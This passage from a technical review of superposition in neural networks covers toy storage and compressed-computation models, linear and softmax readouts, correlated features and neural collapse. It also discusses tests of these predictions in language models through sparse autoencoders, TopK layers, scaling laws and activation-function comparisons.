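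Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order k²/m for this dense solution and k/(√m·log²n) for the sparse one, so the dense solution is better when k is small compared with √m/log²n. The estimate for the dense solution agrees with the curvature calculation. But the comparison has little bearing on the experiment, because with 100 features and 1,000 neurons the formula for q gives 0.67, which is hardly sparse. Newgas also used weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

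The dense solution appeared even when the layer was wide enough to give every pair its own neuron, so a shortage of neurons was not the only reason the network shared them. At about ten active features, training began to find poorer solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than features. One of these returned about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which is not an AND.

### The dispute over compressed computation

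In another toy model, shared neurons seemed to compute more functions than there were neurons. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 rare features. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest. The task resembles the absolute-value task, but this network has a residual connection, which adds the input directly to the output.

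Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to that connection. The network first embeds the features along random directions that aren't quite perpendicular, so the residual connection leaks a little of every feature into the outputs of the others. Training the neurons in this network is equivalent to training a plain ReLU layer on the target

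ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the leaks. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting for M, which is a linear task.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on rare features disappeared. The loss per feature returned to 1/12, the value for computing half of the ReLUs exactly and ignoring the rest, since an ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active. A network trained with leaks also rose to this loss as soon as training continued without them. For small M, the advantage grew with the size of M, and the neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M affects most. Weights constructed from M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

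A month later, Heimersheim, one of the team, reported a version that does share neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and kept the 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons. The network still computed half of the features and ignored the others when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Ignoring half of the features gave a fourth-power loss 28 times as high.

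The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 add up to the same total when squared, but with fourth powers the hundred small errors add up to only a hundredth as much. Neglecting a feature causes large errors, while sharing neurons causes small errors across many outputs. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

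The trained network resembles the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues more than Newgas's dense one. Each feature drives five to seven neurons with weights of about 0.34, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. The layer has no biases, but the remaining weights, about −0.02, have a similar effect because they keep the neurons outside a feature's set at zero when that feature is active. The readout approximately inverts the input weights. A network built from such sets with only three adjustable numbers had a loss 13% higher than the trained network's.

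Squared error was enough to make features share neurons in the absolute-value model. That model had an output ReLU with a bias, which could remove interference, and its features had unequal importance. The compressed-computation network has no output activation, so interference directly affects the loss. This may be why sharing helps that network only when it is trained with a different loss, although no experiment has isolated the cause.

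### What the results leave out about activation functions

Newgas, Bhagat and colleagues, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim all trained only ReLU layers. The curvature calculation predicts that squaring neurons would compute ANDs more accurately than ReLU neurons at the same width, and that tanh neurons would do badly without biases, but these experiments test neither prediction. A fair test would tune the biases separately for each function and use the same loss for all of them, because changing the loss alone made the compressed-computation network share its neurons.

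The proofs about ANDs also assume on/off features. With graded values, a ReLU neuron no longer gives the same output as a product, as in the earlier comparison with bilinear neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used graded values, but their task was to compute a separate ReLU of each feature, which favours ReLU neurons. A task that required multiplying graded features would likewise favour squaring, and the theory doesn't establish which of these functions a real network has to compute.

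## 2025 to 2026: superposition with a linear or softmax readout

In the 2022 storage model, overlap helped the network with a ReLU readout but not the one with a linear readout. The linear result applies when features are independent and the loss counts the squared error on every output, including those for absent features. Researchers have since obtained superposition without a ReLU or any other elementwise filter by changing the loss, using correlated data, or training the network to classify instead of reconstruct.

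### Scoring only the active feature

In an informal experiment in 2025, two researchers trained a storage model with 100 features, two dimensions and the linear readout x′ = WᵀWx + b. Each input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Each of the other features was also present with some probability, at a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone,

L = (x′ₜ − xₜ)²,

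so the outputs for the other 99 features didn't matter.

The researchers then activated one feature at a time and checked whether the corresponding output was the highest. When more than 99% of training inputs contained at least one feature besides the target, 31 of the 100 features passed. When the target was always alone in training, getting more than 50 to pass was fairly easy.

If only the target is active, its readout is ‖wₜ‖²xₜ + bₜ. This equals xₜ whenever the direction wₜ has length 1 and the bias is zero, so the loss would be zero even if all 100 features pointed the same way. Other active features add noise to the target's readout, and spreading the directions around the circle lets much of that noise cancel.

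The usual loss would penalize this arrangement heavily. If 100 features have unit directions spread evenly around a circle, the squared overlaps of one feature's direction with the other 99 add up to 49. Activating that feature at strength 1 therefore causes a squared error of 49, whereas not storing it causes an error of 1.

A short calculation shows how much the false positives have to matter. Suppose that one feature is active at a time, that there are no biases, and that the loss multiplies the squared error on inactive outputs by α. If n directions of squared length s are spread evenly through m dimensions, an active feature at strength 1 adds a loss of

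(1 − s)² + αs²(n/m − 1).

With the best s, this equals α(n/m − 1) / (1 + α(n/m − 1)). Storing m features perfectly and dropping the rest gives an average loss of 1 − m/n. The two losses are equal at α = 1, the tie found earlier for the linear readout. For any α below 1, overlap gives the lower loss. With 100 features in two dimensions and α = 0.01, the loss is 0.33 with overlap and 0.98 when all but two features are dropped.

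A commenter who had tried a similar loss objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, because a real network must also read its features with little interference. The experimenters described selecting the target output as a hidden nonlinearity. The loss ignores the false signals that a ReLU would remove.

Their test for stored features is also easy to fail. With 100 evenly spaced directions, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, and a feature fails if its direction is only 0.2% shorter than its neighbour's.

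### Features that help reconstruct one another

Correlated features can make a linear readout accurate even when the loss counts every output. Take two features in one dimension with W = [0.71, 0.71], so that both readouts return (x₁ + x₂)/2. McGrath's "confused feature" regime used these weights on independent features and recovered half of each feature's variance. If the features have equal variance and correlation ρ, the share recovered is

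R² = (1 + ρ)/2,

which is 0.95 at ρ = 0.9. If the two features are always equal, the readout is perfect. Half of it comes from the feature itself and half from interference.

Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. When the data vary within m or fewer dimensions, the best linear readout is exact. Once the averages are subtracted, the interference on feature i then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of the signal that the feature's own direction does not return. When a set of features is in superposition, Prieto and colleagues say that a feature in it is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to within the tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

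Correlation also makes antipodal pairs less attractive, because their ReLU readout fails when both features are active. For two on/off features, each active with probability p, the total errors are

antipodal pair with a ReLU: 2[p² + ρp(1 − p)]

shared direction with a linear readout: p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

For rare features, the shared direction is better once ρ exceeds about 1/3. Adding a ReLU to the shared direction wouldn't help, because (x₁ + x₂)/2 is already the best estimate of each feature from their sum.

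To study correlations like those in real text, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A feature is 1 if the word appears in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. They trained the usual ReLU storage model on about 1.6 million such passages.

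In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. In the word data, January appears more often with February and December than with August. A principal component analysis of that data alone gives the same circle. A linear decoder recovered the months from the model's stored vectors with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to the others.

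The width of the layer affects which arrangement the ReLU model uses. The switch from a circle to antipodal pairs at six dimensions, described earlier, happened in a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations run around a circle. The pairs lasted up to ten dimensions, and at twelve each feature had its own dimension. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit into antipodal pairs. In a narrower layer, some overlaps must be positive, which probably explains why the switch happens at six dimensions.

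On the text data, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. Adding weight decay brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. Storing every word along a direction of length 1 and filtering the interference gives a total squared weight of about n, or 10,000, while projecting the data onto its m main directions gives only m, or 800. They compared the clusters by eye on two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

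Constructive interference and ReLU filtering can both affect the same word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5, but their readouts were nearly useless when each word was active alone. Other words in the passage improved the readout of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When such words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

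Most words still needed the nonlinearity. In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of R² = 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The 522 may include words that don't benefit from correlation, because a frequent word with almost a whole dimension to itself would also pass the linear test.

Prieto and colleagues connect these results to language models, in which other researchers had found months arranged in circles and clusters of related features. They also trained a small transformer to report which words had appeared so far in a text, and it developed both structures. This task is close to the reconstruction task, so the resemblance to ordinary language models is suggestive but not conclusive.

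A circle alone doesn't show that features are in superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with no correlations between the numbers in the data, and it still arranged them in circles. The network used the sine and cosine of angles assigned to each number, and plotting the numbers by those values produces a circle. Keeping only the directions for these values gave 94% accuracy, and removing them gave 3%.

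### Softmax outputs with more classes than dimensions

Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. SoLU, by contrast, applies softmax to hidden neurons. Many classifiers have far more classes than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that scores more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 dimensions.

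The score of class k is wₖ·h, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The other scores matter only relative to the correct one, so an absent class can score well above zero without much harm if the correct class scores higher.

Place ten unit directions evenly around a circle, and let the stored vector for each class equal its direction. The correct class then scores 1, and its two neighbours score cos 36° = 0.81. The margin is

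1 − cos 36° ≈ 0.19.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant enlarges the margin. The network can do this by lengthening its vectors or lowering the temperature, the number by which some classifiers divide their scores.

| Scale of the scores | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.99 |

With 100 classes on the circle, the margin shrinks to 0.002, and reaching a probability of 0.99 takes a scale of about 2,700 instead of 28. Two dimensions can in principle hold any number of classes, but the scale must grow with the square of the number of classes.

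The correct class also gets the highest score at half strength, since halving h halves every score. But the arrangement is unreliable when several classes are active. If one class is active at strength 1 and another, 72 degrees away, is active at more than about 0.38, the stored vector points closest to the class between them, so that inactive class gets the highest score.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out which arrangements are best. In neural collapse, which appears late in the training of classifiers, the final vectors of all examples in a class move to nearly the same point. With at most m + 1 classes, these points form a regular simplex. Jiang and colleagues extended the theory to more classes by treating the final vectors as free variables of length 1 and letting the temperature approach zero.

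In their theory, the best class directions form a softmax code, which maximizes the smallest distance from any class direction to the convex hull of the others. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them. This distance, called the margin, is 0.19 for the ten directions on the circle, the same as the margin in the scores. Jiang and colleagues proved that even spacing is best in two dimensions. For a given margin, the dimension needed grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of classes.

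Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, showed that the best arrangements for m + 2 to 2m classes are exactly those in which no two directions have a positive overlap. At 2m classes, these are antipodal pairs. The ReLU readout also avoids interference from a single active feature in these arrangements, so the two readouts favour the same geometry up to 2m classes. Beyond 2m, the best arrangement is so far known only in two dimensions.

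Which of these arrangements has the lowest loss depends on temperature. With six classes in four dimensions, the candidates are two triangles or a tetrahedron plus an antipodal pair. At a temperature of 1, the two triangles have a slightly lower loss (0.936 compared with 0.937), but at 0.2 the tetrahedron and pair do (0.0203 compared with 0.0211). Alcala and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. Groups of nearly equal size have the lowest loss at sufficiently high temperatures, and one large group plus pairs has the lowest loss at sufficiently low temperatures.

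Trained networks partly follow the theory. It predicts the shape that the class directions form, but the data affect which class gets which direction. Jiang and colleagues narrowed the final layer of an image classifier to ten dimensions and trained it on 100 classes. At low temperature, the class directions approached a softmax code, and the low temperature was also necessary for high accuracy. In another test, they used two dimensions and four classes, so the best directions were at right angles. Standard training placed cats and dogs next to each other in all five runs. Forcing them to opposite sides gave 90.0% accuracy, while the other two arrangements gave about 92%.

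Stevinson and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy loss and no elementwise activation function. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to name the class with the most. It compressed the evidence and computed the class scores linearly. Accuracy was above 95% with as many as 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A version with a ReLU and biases on the scores reached 97% at that size, so filtering out interference was hardly necessary.

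With seven classes in two dimensions, these networks represented classes that often occurred together in perpendicular directions, whereas related words clustered in the BOWS word models. A classifier has to choose between two classes that occur together, but a reconstruction model can return both.

The softmax argument does not hold for a class whose direction lies inside the convex hull of the others, because that class can never have the highest score in a readout without biases. Among the ten directions, this would happen to any whose length fell below 0.81 of its neighbours'. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for such classes and found them in 13 translation models and in none of the seven language models. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy.

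Language modelling also breaks the theory's assumptions. Some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can precede different tokens, and training stops long before the error reaches zero. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, with 29,233 token classes and at most 1,024 dimensions. As the models grew and trained longer, the average vectors for the classes spread more evenly over a sphere. For many arrangements, the theory also predicts that these vectors align with the tokens' readout directions, but they did not align more closely.

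### When data and loss matter more than the activation

The table gives each readout's average loss when the network stores all ten features with overlap, along the ten directions on the circle, and when it stores two perfectly and drops the other eight. One on/off feature is active at a time, and each is equally likely. Only the ReLU readout has a bias. Each readout uses its best vector lengths except the softmax, which has a fixed scale of 30.

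| Readout and loss | Ten overlapping features | Two stored features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error on every output | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Linear, squared error on the active output only | 0 | 0.8 |
| ReLU, squared error on every output | 0 | 0.8 |
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 0.006 | 1.84 |

Adding a ReLU to the linear readout makes overlap worthwhile, and so does ignoring the inactive outputs. The ReLU's perfect score depends on the features being either on or off, because its bias must cancel a false signal of 0.81 and therefore also erases a feature at half strength. The softmax still ranks that feature highest.

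Even for a linear readout of independent features, whether superposition succeeds depends on how error is measured. With 100,000 random directions in 10,000 dimensions, one active feature causes a false signal of about 0.01 in each other output. The squares of these errors add up to about 10, which is worse than the error of 1 from not storing the feature. Yet every output is probably correct to within 0.1, so a network with a fixed tolerance could still use this arrangement. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that one linear readout can recover n features to within ε, when at most k are active, using a width of order k² log n / ε².

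The loss can also matter more than the activation in networks that do contain a ReLU. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's compressed-computation network dropped half its features when trained with squared error, but shared neurons among all of them when trained with every higher power of the error they tried.

A filtering nonlinearity matters most when features are nearly independent and many small errors on absent features add up in the loss. The first condition holds less well for words, because they are correlated. The second holds less well for next-token prediction, because the loss depends only on how the scores compare with one another. Hidden layers have no loss of their own, so which errors matter there depends on what later layers compute from the features.

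## 2023 to 2026: testing the toy predictions in trained language models

Because nobody knows a language model's features, researchers can't count the features or read their overlaps from WᵀW, as they can in a toy model. They estimate superposition indirectly, for example from how easily people can describe the neurons, how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations, or how the loss changes with the model's width. Researchers also can't control superposition in a trained network. In a toy model they can increase it by making the features rarer, but they can't choose how rare the features of English are.

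### Measuring superposition by proxy

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people don't notice but the network gets them wrong. An attacker could slightly activate many overlapping features so that their interference adds up in one readout. Gorton and Lewis ran the same test on toy models, where they could measure superposition, and on an image classifier, where they needed a proxy.

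The toy network was the ReLU storage model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, apart from a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition. However, the count of features per dimension sums the squared lengths of the feature vectors, so it would also fall if adversarial training only shortened them.

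For the classifier, a ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations, keeping the number of active autoencoder features the same. The more robust versions had lower reconstruction error, which they took as a sign of less superposition, since a network that stores more features gives the autoencoder more to represent. They could think of no other explanation, but robust training may make activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features within those directions overlap as much as before.

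The result can depend on the proxy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of features from the entropy of the autoencoder's activations. Four equally active autoencoder features count as four, but if one of them dominates, the four count as little more than one. Shi and colleagues note that this count sometimes rises as networks become more robust.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested autoencoders on a small language model. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. An autoencoder with the right number of features and the right number active reconstructed one layer's output with a normalized error of 0.038. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest vector in the autoencoder was 0.465. A transcoder, which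 predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence about which features a layer stores or how they overlap.

### Why neurons can be shared without superposition

Another approach is to make superposition impossible and see whether each neuron then represents a single feature. Bricken and colleagues trained language models with increasingly sparse activations, up to models in which only one neuron fires at a time. With only one neuron active, a layer can't represent a feature by a combination of neurons, so it has no superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. The team described this result without giving measurements.

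They explained it with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The network can make one prediction when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't.

- If the neuron fires only on A, the prediction is perfect for a quarter of inputs. For the rest, the network must spread its probability over three tokens, so the loss is (3/4)·ln 3 = 0.82.
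- If the neuron fires on A and B, there are always two tokens left to choose between, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69.

The shared neuron gives the lower loss, although the network can no longer distinguish A from B. An on-off neuron can lower the cross-entropy by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and only if it fires on half of the inputs. With 100 equally common features, a neuron that fires on 50 of them reaches this maximum, while a neuron dedicated to one feature lowers the loss by 0.06.

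Squared error doesn't favor sharing in this way. The table compares the two losses, with squared error measured between the predicted probabilities and the correct token. In the last two columns, A occurs on 30% of inputs and the other three features split the rest equally.

| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy, equal frequencies | Squared error, equal frequencies | Cross-entropy, A more common | Squared error, A more common |
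|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When the features are equally common, squared error is the same however the neuron divides them. When A is more common, squared error favors the dedicated neuron, while cross-entropy still favors the shared one. Most toy models in this literature use squared error, so they may overstate the advantage of dedicated neurons in a language model.

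Bricken and colleagues originally expected that a model without superposition would perform much worse but still be valuable for research. These experiments were a main reason they turned from architecture to sparse autoencoders. The example doesn't apply to autoencoders, because their reconstruction loss is a squared error.

The argument depends on a shortage of neurons, not on the activation function. With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. Features might therefore be less likely to share neurons in a layer that has many more.

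### Many neurons, few of them active

Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer language models on TinyStories in which each MLP layer applies a ReLU and then TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Unlike SoLU, which only shrinks the weaker activations, TopK removes them, so a later LayerNorm can't restore them.

The 35 trained models had between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer, with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. All used the same random seed and order of training data, so models of equal width differ only in K. To score a model, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

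| Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

At the same width, TopK raised the score by 0.2. Widening the layer 32-fold without TopK raised it by half as much. But the TopK model with 8,192 neurons had the same loss as the model with 1,024 neurons and no TopK. Across all 35 models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raised the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide offset the increase.

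The score gives less weight to weak firings, because the sorting test drew a neuron's active examples in proportion to their strength. The blinded study of SoLU has the same weakness to a greater degree. The models are also small, children's stories are simple text, and there was one training run per setting. A score of 0.866 doesn't mean that every neuron has one meaning, so the result is compatible with what Bricken and colleagues concluded about fully monosemantic models.

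Because the sparse model's neurons are mostly interpretable, they can serve the same purpose as the known features in a toy model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse layer from a language model and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons.

Ordinary language models may also need less modification than the toy models suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. But a neuron that matters to a task can also represent other features, so this doesn't measure how many neurons are dedicated to a single feature.

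### Changing only the activation function

Other controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 measured only the models' performance, and the differences were small. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tried GELU, ReLU and SiLU as the gating function in otherwise identical small models. SiLU gave the best perplexity, a measure of prediction error, GELU gave the best average accuracy on other tasks, and ReLU was slightly worse. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in much larger models. SwiGLU had the lower training loss, and the gap grew with computation, reaching 1%.

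These results provide little evidence about superposition. In the informal toy experiments with 26 activation functions, networks with similar losses differed greatly in how much superposition they had. Among the recent comparisons, only the TopK experiment changed a single function in a language model and also examined its neurons.

### Superposition and scaling laws

The loss of language models falls predictably as they grow. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines whether interference between features stored in superposition could explain the rate.

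They used the ReLU storage model with up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, with one active at a time on average. They used weight decay to control superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones. With negative weight decay, which pushes every feature direction towards length 1, it stored all of them. The activation function was the same throughout, so the change in weight decay alone moved the network between the two regimes.

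When there is little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network drops. Active features take values between 0 and 2, whose average square is 4/3, so the loss is about

L = (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over the dropped features.

How fast the loss falls with width m depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, and there are far more features than dimensions, the loss falls roughly as m^(−(α − 1)). With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%.

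When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from overlaps. The average squared overlap of n unit directions in m dimensions can't be lower than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 10,240 features it is 0.0155 in 64 dimensions and 0.0077 in 128, so doubling the width halves the interference. The trained networks followed this prediction. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as m^(−a) and found a = 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. The loss fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest, with α above about 1.5.

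The readout's activation function should affect the size of this loss but not how fast it falls. In the one-feature formula of Chen and colleagues, the error from an overlap g is proportional to g², and so to 1/m, both without a bias and with a bias of −g/2. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument but couldn't solve for the best weights and biases. If they are right, we can't tell from a measured exponent which activation function a network uses.

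"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" applied its theory to language models by treating each token as a feature and the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores as the toy model's weight matrix, W. It examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a nonzero vector, although there were far more tokens than dimensions, so the paper concluded that the models were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, with considerable noise.

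They then fitted the loss on four text datasets by

L = C/mᵃ + a constant for each family and dataset.

The constant covers uncertainty in language that no model can remove. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they estimated that the number of parameters grows as m to the power 2.52. Loss in these models is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.35, so it is proportional to m to the power −0.88.

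Both exponents are close to 1, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained matrix would pass the overlap test. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss comes from processing in the layers, which their toy model leaves out. They suggest that this part of the loss may shrink at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers.

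The language models also reached this state without negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues suspect that softmax and cross-entropy are the cause, which would fit the earlier finding that a softmax readout makes overlap worthwhile without an elementwise filter. They recommend encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas SoLU and TopK are meant to reduce neuron sharing. They did not test this recommendation on a language model.

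### Which predictions have been tested

| Prediction from toy models or theory | Test in language models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A function that suppresses weaker neurons gives more neurons with one meaning | SoLU, up to 50 billion parameters; TopK, five-layer models | Supported, mainly for strong firings; no clear gain in the largest SoLU model |
| Preventing neurons from sharing features costs performance | The same models | Supported: SoLU without the extra LayerNorm performed worse, and TopK needed more neurons |
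| Cross-entropy favors shared neurons even without superposition | Bricken and colleagues, models with one active neuron at a time | Neurons stayed polysemantic; no measurements |
| Interference makes the loss fall as 1/m | Open models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters | Consistent, but other causes could give the same rate |
| Correlated features form circles and clusters | Months and related features in language models | Similar shapes occur; Prieto and colleagues reproduced them in a small transformer with a simpler task |
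| tanh gives much less superposition than ReLU, and GELU probably somewhat less | None | Unknown; comparisons of activation functions measure loss |
| A bilinear layer can't filter interference with a threshold | Bilinear models of up to about 500 million parameters | Performance close to gated layers; superposition not compared |
| Running only some blocks of neurons on each input reduces superposition | No direct test known to Shi and colleagues | Unknown |

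The ranking of activation functions is untested, and it matters most for current models, which use GELU or gated layers. The closest evidence is another toy experiment. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (*Revenge of Monosemanticity*, 2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters, where a different direction determined the correct output in each cluster. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lined up with the directions relevant to one cluster, and measured how much of its activity (the mean square of its output) came from that cluster.

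| Function | Neurons that matter to the output | Share of these that specialize | Share of a specialized neuron's activity from its own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 65% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 44% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 67% |

GELU ranks first by the share of important neurons that are specialized, but last by how exclusively those specialized neurons respond to their own cluster. ReGLU's neurons are the most exclusive, perhaps because its gate can shut a neuron off completely on inputs from other clusters, while GELU and SwiGLU leave a small output. The ranking depends on whether the experimenter examines a neuron's weights or its activity. Researchers comparing activation functions in language models would face the same choice, without knowing in advance which clusters to look for.
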